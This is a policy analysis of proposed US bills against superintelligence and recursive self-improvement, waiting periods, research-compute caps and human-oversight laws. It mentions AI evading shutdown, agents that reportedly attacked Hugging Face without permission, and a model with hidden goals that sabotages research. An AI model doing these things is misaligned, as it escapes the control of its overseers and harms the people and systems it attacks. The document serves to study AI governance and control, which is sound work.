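Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, announced a bill on 28 September but appears not to have introduced it by early December. According to the summary he gave CNBC, as described by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve". It would also prohibit models that rewrite, without human involvement, their own basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down.

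Developers could do this work only once the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved it. The agency would set standards for testing, human control, isolated test environments and kill switches. It would also license training and deployment, and auditors inside each company would report to it. The "ban" is therefore closer to a licensing system, and how much it would forbid once the agency began granting approvals depends on standards that nobody has written yet.

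Khanna's definition is narrow. He told NBC that he meant "AI that can train itself" and that nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Under that definition, the ban would not stop anything developers do today. A company could also argue that people still train its models as long as an employee starts each training run. The phrase "recursively self-improve" could cover much more, so the bill would need to specify which kinds of help from AI count.

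Sina's *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026) describes a bill that would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and would set a strict liability standard.

Developers would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. This could be the strictest part of the bill. Anthropic has told investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover catastrophic AI damage. If the agency required cover for such damage and no insurer would sell it, nobody could release a model, whether or not the model had helped to build itself.

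### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. Their bill would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

The pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A cluster of chips that takes almost twelve days to reach the usual American threshold of 10^26 would reach this one in about 28 hours. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would cover new models of that scale.

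During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. A company that discovered its chatbot could help with a biological weapon might be unable to retrain it. The Standard's summary of the House bill lists no exception for safety fixes. The company could perhaps add a separate filter, or take the chatbot offline.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had the required safety rules in place. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget, which is unusual for companies facing a new regulator, but an equally strong reason to lobby for weak rules. A president who disliked the pause could appoint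 people willing to write such rules.

After the pause, companies would need authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

The permanent ban covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. An earlier summary, reported in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, was broader and covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or be easily modified to do so.

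The newer wording still doesn't make clear which models would count as superintelligent. A model that beats the average adult in 70 fields out of 100 but the best experts in only 20 is superintelligent if the standard is the average adult, but not if it is the best experts. No one can safely run a direct test of whether a model could overthrow a government. A 2025 Senate bill defined superintelligence partly by another test, whether an AI can operate autonomously for long periods, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

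The ban also covers systems with "precursor" traits, which HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement. This part of the bill probably matters most in the near term, because a model could show one of these traits long before it outperformed people in most fields.

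Company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its assets and its legal existence, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Unlike small fines, these penalties are large enough to deter almost anyone. But an executive who can't tell exactly what the limit is would have to stay far below it.

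### Why a compute trigger ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If a capability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* months it takes

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

A capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 3.5 × 10^25 in a year and fewer than the 10^25 trigger after 27 months. This estimate is rough. The number of operations needed could plausibly halve every five to 14 months, so falling below the trigger could take between 17 months and almost four years.

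Under the House bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, and would have to cut it by about 65% each time to keep covering models with the same capability. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge can only raise the threshold. One reason to raise it is that cheaper chips bring more and more ordinary models above any fixed threshold. But a single threshold can't exclude ordinary models and still cover dangerous ones that take less computing to train.

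Recursive self-improvement, which these bills are meant to prevent, would make a compute trigger fail faster. If AI systems doing research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every four months, and developers could reach the capability in the example without meeting the trigger after about 13 months.

### Pachocki's shared thresholds

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers share a set of capability thresholds. One of his measures is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Suppose a model predicts four pieces of text and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely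 options.

Developers can easily measure perplexity and track it during training. A perplexity trigger also avoids the main flaw of a compute trigger, because an algorithm that makes a model predict text more accurately lowers its perplexity even if the number of operations stays the same.

A threshold's effect on the race depends on what developers must do when they reach it. Suppose they all had to stop for outside tests. The first to arrive would gain little by rushing if it also had to wait for its rivals to catch up. But if every company waited the same number of weeks, the leader would keep its lead and still want to arrive first. A threshold that only required a report would hardly change the incentive to rush.

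Perplexity could mislead regulators because models divide text into pieces differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 50, a perplexity of 4 for the first is equivalent to 16 for the second. Measuring per character fixes this. A model may also have seen the test text during training, which makes its score look better than it should, so evaluators need fresh text.

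The harder problem is that a model can become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and may even make that prediction worse. Better tools and more time to think can also improve a model's performance without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore comply with a perplexity threshold while its model became far more capable. Perplexity seems useful as an early warning, but a threshold for self-improvement would also need direct tests of how well a model does AI research.

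### Is a ban on superintelligence a good idea?

Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, a situation in which "you hit the brakes." Some people inside the companies agree, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer. Speaking for himself, he said the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity," according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

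A ban has a practical advantage over an approval process, because reviewers don't have to decide whether a superintelligent system is safe, which nobody knows how to show. It would also remove the reward for building superintelligence first, although companies would still compete to build the most capable systems the ban allows.

Supporters of a limit don't think it means giving up the AI people already use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications. It would let development resume once that can be done without catastrophic risks, whereas the Sanders and Casar ban is permanent. If the benefits of superintelligence would be enormous, a permanent ban needs much stronger evidence than a temporary one.

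Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors describe today's AI as having traits the bill would ban. This criticism is fair because the sponsors warn in their statement that models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI," and both abilities resemble the precursor traits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission, so the model behind them might be illegal under the bill.

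The sponsors can answer that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model with one wouldn't have to be destroyed. But developers can't yet reliably remove a capability, and hacking skill is hard to separate from the skill of finding and fixing security flaws. A ban on what a model does outside its authorized tests would be easier to defend than a ban on what it could do.

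Ordinary engineering and safety work raise the same difficulty. Casar says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans." The words "instead of humans" suggest he would allow coding assistants, but the same model may be able to replace researchers, write chip code and grade answers for safety. Khanna's approach could handle this better, since his agency could approve harmless uses. But developers would then depend on how quickly it approved them, and a small safety team might wait as long as a large capabilities team.

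Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, argues that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the technology. Both bills leave the technical rules to a specialist agency, which answers his objection well for licensing but less well for prison sentences. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" is an obvious candidate for such a challenge.

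A narrower law against letting a highly capable model direct the training of its successor without human approval would have a better chance in court and would leave most current research unaffected. Supporters of a full ban could fairly reply that companies might still get very close to superintelligence with a human approving every step.

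## How much time would waiting periods and research-compute caps buy?

A government could slow AI-driven research without banning it. A waiting period would stop a developer from using a new model for capabilities research until a fixed time after training. A research-compute cap would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. The time gained from either measure depends on how much AI already speeds up research and how much more the next models will speed it up.

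### How fast is AI research moving now?

The best public estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR used an index that puts a model's scores on many benchmarks onto one scale, and compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. According to Infobae, they have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

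METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of the extra year.

Anthropic's own published figures were lower. In August it publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Zvi notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

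The figures "at least 1.5" and 1.9 are compatible, and METR says its figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included models that Anthropic hasn't released. But METR found that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The 1.9 is still uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on messier work. If progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

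Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are right, a company speeds up less than its employees do. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at half the work in a 100-day project but can't help with the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. The project would then take about 54 days, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

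### What a waiting period forbids

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, the developer couldn't use the new model to make future models more capable, but its researchers could keep using the old one. The waiting period wouldn't by itself stop the developer from selling the new model to customers.

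Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capabilities research. It may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the trial exempts work on alignment, security and safety. The exemption is sensible because, for two weeks, safety researchers have a better tool than their colleagues in capabilities research. But Anthropic decides which work counts as safety, and some work advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a program that finds errors in training data could make the next model safer and more capable.

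The proposal also leaves room for argument about when the waiting period starts, because developers train models in stages and can keep adjusting them for months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a variant in which the period would start when an auditor receives a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a company can't file an early version and then use a better one. The auditor can't reconstruct the model from the hash, so the company can keep the weights secret.

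Under this variant, the company could use the new version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find. The company could keep training the model during the wait. The post rejects a ban on further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

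The variant also deals with a loophole in the word "significantly": ten insignificant upgrades of 3% each would make a model 34% better. The post proposes comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait, so that small upgrades add up until they trigger a new wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

### Why the waits don't simply add up

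In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimates how much delay Anthropic's trial might achieve. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. By the same reasoning, six 60-day waits would add up to 360 days, almost a year.

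Häggström makes it clear that he is being generous, because this sum assumes that research stops completely during each wait. In fact researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. In a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model get through work that would have taken 40 days with the new one. The wait has therefore cost them only 20 days. In general, if the wait lasts *L* days and the new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one,

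days lost = *L* × (1 − 1/*g*)

| How much faster research goes with each new model | Lost in one 60-day wait | Lost in six 60-day waits | Lost in six 14-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 33 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 120 days | 28 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 180 days | 42 days |
| 4 times | 45 days | 270 days | 63 days |
| Research impossible without the new model | 60 days | 360 days | 84 days |

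The first row may be closest to the truth at the moment. With AI that makes people 6 times as fast at half the work, the 100-day project above takes about 58 days. With AI that makes them 12 times as fast at that half, it takes about 54. The project speeds up by only 8% because the other half of the work still takes 50 days. A 60-day wait for the better model would therefore delay the project by about four days. The waits would cause longer delays as AI learned to do the half it can't do now.

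The formula holds only if the wait ends before the next model is ready, which may already be untrue at Anthropic. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. That is roughly one every five or six weeks. If each had been a significant advance, a 90-day wait would have kept Anthropic's capabilities researchers from using the July model until October, by which time two newer models may have been finished.

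Being several models behind matters a lot if models are improving quickly. If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a company using a model three generations old works at only 30% of the speed it could reach with the newest one. Waiting periods therefore have most of their effect late in a takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

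Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated these delays with a much more detailed model. Its first milestone is AI that is as good as the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and its second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the project's median estimates, including one for the research-compute cap described below.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
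|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
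| 15% cap on research computing, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

The first milestone is delayed by about one waiting period. The second is delayed longer, partly because more waiting periods come before it and partly because models are improving faster by then.

Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60- to 90-day figures generous. He assumes the rule covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only significant ones. If developers could use minor upgrades immediately, the delay would probably be shorter.

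The six-week delay appears to have surprisingly little effect. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, but continued its other research. Its staff could still look for better algorithms and improve existing models, so starting later probably produces a better model. Lifland thinks his group's estimate of the resulting overall delay is slightly too low, but even twice that estimate would be less than a week.

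### Inside a takeoff model

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), another AI Futures Project proposal, lists four inputs that a slowdown can reduce: computing power for training, computing power for experiments, human labor and automated labor. Automated labor creates a feedback loop, because each better model does more of the research and so brings the next model sooner.

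Something also pushes the other way. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further step usually takes more work. A very simple takeoff model needs only these two forces. Suppose each new model makes research *g* times as fast, but its successor takes *d* times as much work. If the first new model takes *T* months, the *n*th takes

*T* × (*d*/*g*)^(*n* − 1)

If *g* is larger than *d*, each model arrives sooner than the last and progress keeps accelerating. If *d* is larger, progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research. With *T* = 6 and *g* = 1.5, six generations take 22 months if each needs 1.2 times as much work as the one before (*d* = 1.2), 36 months if *d* = 1.5, and 60 months if *d* = 1.8.

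So a modest change in one number, which nobody can measure well in advance, moves the finish from less than two years to five. The AI Futures Project's own model has many more parts but is also very uncertain, and Lifland presents the delays it estimates as medians of wide distributions. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* also argues that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move forecast dates dramatically. Zvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it higher.

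METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the 12 months after its assessment. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

The uncertainty affects the two policies differently. In the simple model, a 60-day wait adds 20 days per generation whether the six generations take 22 months or 60, because the delay depends on *g* and not on *d*. A cap slows all the work by the same proportion, so it adds less time when development is faster. If it halved the speed of research, it would add 60 months to the slow scenario and 22 months to the fast one, which is still much more than the waits would add.

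### Moving computers from research to customers

Larsen and Dean illustrate their cap with a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Their proposal would nearly swap the two shares.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
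| Safety and other research that adds little to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The numbers are an example, not any company's accounts, and they don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The first row is slightly too low because companies train models on some of their customers' conversations. Counting this as capabilities work brings the totals to 66% before and 20% after.

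A cap on research compute could therefore slow development but expand deployment. The company in the example would have 2.7 times as much computing power for its customers. It could lower its prices, raise its usage limits or let agents work on a problem for longer. A hospital could use the current model more, and more cheaply, but it would wait longer for a better one. Waiting periods don't move computing power to customers in this way.

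A cap also wouldn't slow research by as much as it cut research computing, because human and automated researchers would keep working and would choose their experiments more carefully. If speed varies with the square root of computing power, cutting research's share of computing from 64% to 15% leaves the company with 23% of its research computing but about 48% of its speed. Work that would have taken a year then takes about 25 months. This 13-month delay is close to Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, although their model is far more complicated. If speed fell in proportion to computing power instead, the same work would take more than four years.

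A cap set as a *share* of a company's computing power allows more research computing as the company buys more chips. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, 15% of it would exceed 64% of today's total after about 16 months. Serving more customers could speed this up, because their payments would help to buy the chips. A government that wanted research to stay slow would have to keep lowering the cap.

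Someone also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This is stricter than the exemption in Anthropic's 14-day trial and leaves less room to relabel capabilities work as safety work, but it could discourage safety work that also improves the product. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Their plan also depends on auditors being able to check a company's records of how it used its chips.

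In August the AI Futures Project suggested avoiding this problem by setting minimum shares instead of a maximum. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on "transparent" safety work, for which it would publish all the code and results with few exceptions. An auditor wouldn't have to judge whether that work was about safety, because a company that cheated by doing capabilities research would be giving the results to its rivals. These minimums would leave only 5% for everything else, so they are much tighter than a 15% cap.

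### Are the delays too short?

Häggström says he can hardly find words for how inadequate Anthropic's 14 days are. The AI Futures Project estimates the trial's effect at two to four weeks, which makes it look even weaker than Häggström's figure of 84 days does. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless rivals have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

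Supporters of waiting periods mostly agree that 60 to 90 days is too short. Lifland wants a longer one, and in August his group suggested that companies might use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. At Anthropic's recent pace, that would leave its capabilities researchers about six or seven models behind. Larsen and Dean say that even the year gained from a 15% cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable.

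The value of a few months' delay depends on what would happen during it. According to Zvi, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano said after METR's report that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, a two-month delay would help only if a government or a company used it to decide on stronger measures. If research gets harder quickly and the danger is five years away, two months matter even less. The best argument for the 14-day trial is that a company would learn how to follow such a rule before a longer one becomes law, which Lifland also counts in its favor.

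The estimates of delay leave out another benefit of a long wait, which would be valuable even if the wait didn't postpone anything. A model with hidden goals couldn't start sabotaging research, or giving its successor the same goals, until its developer had studied it for months.

### Do the delays cost too much?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays. If advanced AI could cure diseases that now kill people, a delay would mean the deaths of people it could have saved. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that he favors fast progress until AI is highly capable, then a brief pause to study the real systems before full deployment. In his analysis, very long delays are rarely best unless the initial risk is extremely high and safety improves at just the right intermediate pace.

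About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of it. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by only 0.075 points. If the risk is 10% or more, and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, the delay would save more people than it lost in either case. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

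Bostrom's argument fits waiting periods better than caps. A waiting period begins once a model exists, so researchers can study the system they are worried about. With a cap that starts in January 2027, part of the extra time comes before the most dangerous models exist. But a cap gives the public more access to current AI, which already has some of the benefits Bostrom worries about losing.

How much a rule sets a company back depends mainly on whether its rivals face the same rule. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Amodei has said that Anthropic lost a large part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. A national rule would remove most of this disadvantage relative to other American developers, but not relative to Chinese ones.

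Investors don't seem to have expected Anthropic's recent delays to cost it much. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the 14-day wait and explained the six-week delay, according to Tech Trenches. The rise is imperfect evidence, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so its customers had little reason to notice the delays.

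### Would safety research use the time well?

Anthropic says its six-week delay let it move more staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So a company can do useful work during a short delay, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. But this is the company's own count, with no indication of how serious the issues were. Finding software flaws is also familiar work, whereas nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

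More people and chips may not solve the second problem. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from solving it with high confidence, even with AI to help them. If he is right, a one-year delay would mostly buy time for politics. Amodei is more optimistic and thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, in which case a few well-used months could make a large difference.

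The computing power available for safety research per step in capabilities may be a better measure than the number of days gained. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power for safety and similar research rises from 4% to 11%, or 2.75 times. If capabilities also advanced half as fast, that research would have 5.5 times as much computing power for each step. A waiting period that doesn't require safety work could leave that ratio almost unchanged, since a company could let its new model sit idle for 60 days while its researchers kept working with the old one. To make the time useful, a legislator would require safety testing during the wait or combine the wait with a minimum share of computing power for safety.

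## Do rules that keep people in charge of critical decisions work?

Human oversight rules restrict which decisions organizations can hand over to the models they already have. They do not restrict development, unlike waiting periods and research-compute caps, which slow the development of new models. Oversight rules mostly apply to employers, insurers, banks and armies, so they affect frontier developers mainly by changing what those customers want to buy.

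### Three rules for one refusal

Suppose a surgeon asks a health insurer to pay for a back operation, and the insurer's software concludes that the operation isn't medically necessary.

If the rule bars AI from deciding, the software can gather the records, but a doctor at the insurer has to read them and decide. If a person must approve, the software drafts the refusal and the doctor signs it before it goes out. If a person only has to be able to intervene, the refusal goes out at once, and a doctor looks at it only if the patient appeals or somebody notices a problem.

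People can sign off on decisions they have barely reviewed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, working from a list produced by software, refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The software did simple matching and was far less capable than a frontier model, but a better model wouldn't have made the doctors read the requests more closely.

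A different weakness of review on request is that few people ask for it. California state senator Josh Becker cited figures showing that American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

Appeals often succeed. The health research group KFF found that patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023. Insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals nobody appealed were probably wrong less often, but it would be surprising if most of them were right.

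### Credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result, so the prohibition often becomes a right to request review.

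The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by hiring someone to sign off on automated decisions. CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) partly closed that loophole. A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

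The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the applicant's score to her, and the bank would have no explanation to give. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells rankings of job applicants, if employers almost always follow them. Such a company would benefit if its customers used some judgment of their own and could prove it.

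The digital rights group EDRi (2026) says the European Commission proposed to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' position dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The states agreed their final position in October, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 stays in force in the meantime. Britain has replaced its own version with four new articles, which permit more automated decisions if safeguards are in place.

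### California's rules on medical cover and dismissal

California has the strictest of the three rules for medical cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for the decision. It normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger.

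The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can probably still automate those, although another sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, and a court could read that to cover approvals too. Automating only approvals would usefully discourage insurers from refusing inexpensive care. If a refusal takes $25 of a doctor's time and an approval takes none, an insurer loses money by refusing a $20 blood test.

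But the law sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor who reads the software's conclusion and agrees in two seconds has broken the duty to consider the patient's circumstances, but an inspector would struggle to prove it. Violations of a newer law, AB 1979, could be just as hard to prove. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

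California will require human approval for dismissals from 1 July 2027 under SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law could affect many workplaces. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* cites an OECD survey in which 90% of the American managers polled said they had at least one tool for managing staff by algorithm.

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, it must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker in writing that it did so. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer can't use it.

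The law's weak point is that the reviewer can corroborate the result with the same data the system used. Suppose warehouse software flags a worker as slow because her scanner kept failing. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find that it matches the software's result. To find the mistake, he would have to talk to her or her supervisor, which the law allows but doesn't require.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $180, so the penalty alone deters an employer only if the chance of paying it is above 36%. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue for punitive damages. Once they show that an employer used such a system to discipline someone, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives employers a good reason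 to keep records of their reviews. The law doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over its meaning.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, all of which the earlier bill covered (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). It therefore does not protect app drivers who work as contractors when an algorithm closes their accounts.

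### Designing for oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit, to design them so that the people overseeing them can spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it if they choose. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the European Commission's *Article 14* describes as relying automatically or too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act treats oversight as a backstop, aimed especially at risks that persist after the other requirements, on matters such as accuracy and data, have been applied.

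These duties don't bind anyone yet. In July the EU postponed them for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts too much of this burden on the companies that build the systems and doesn't properly address design and context as causes of the bias. They also doubt that a duty of awareness would be easy to enforce. An inspector can check that the training slides mention automation bias, but it is harder to check whether a clerk with 300 files to clear by Friday resists it.

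### How often do people catch the mistake?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from around the world and compared what they expect of people with what research shows people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

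Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

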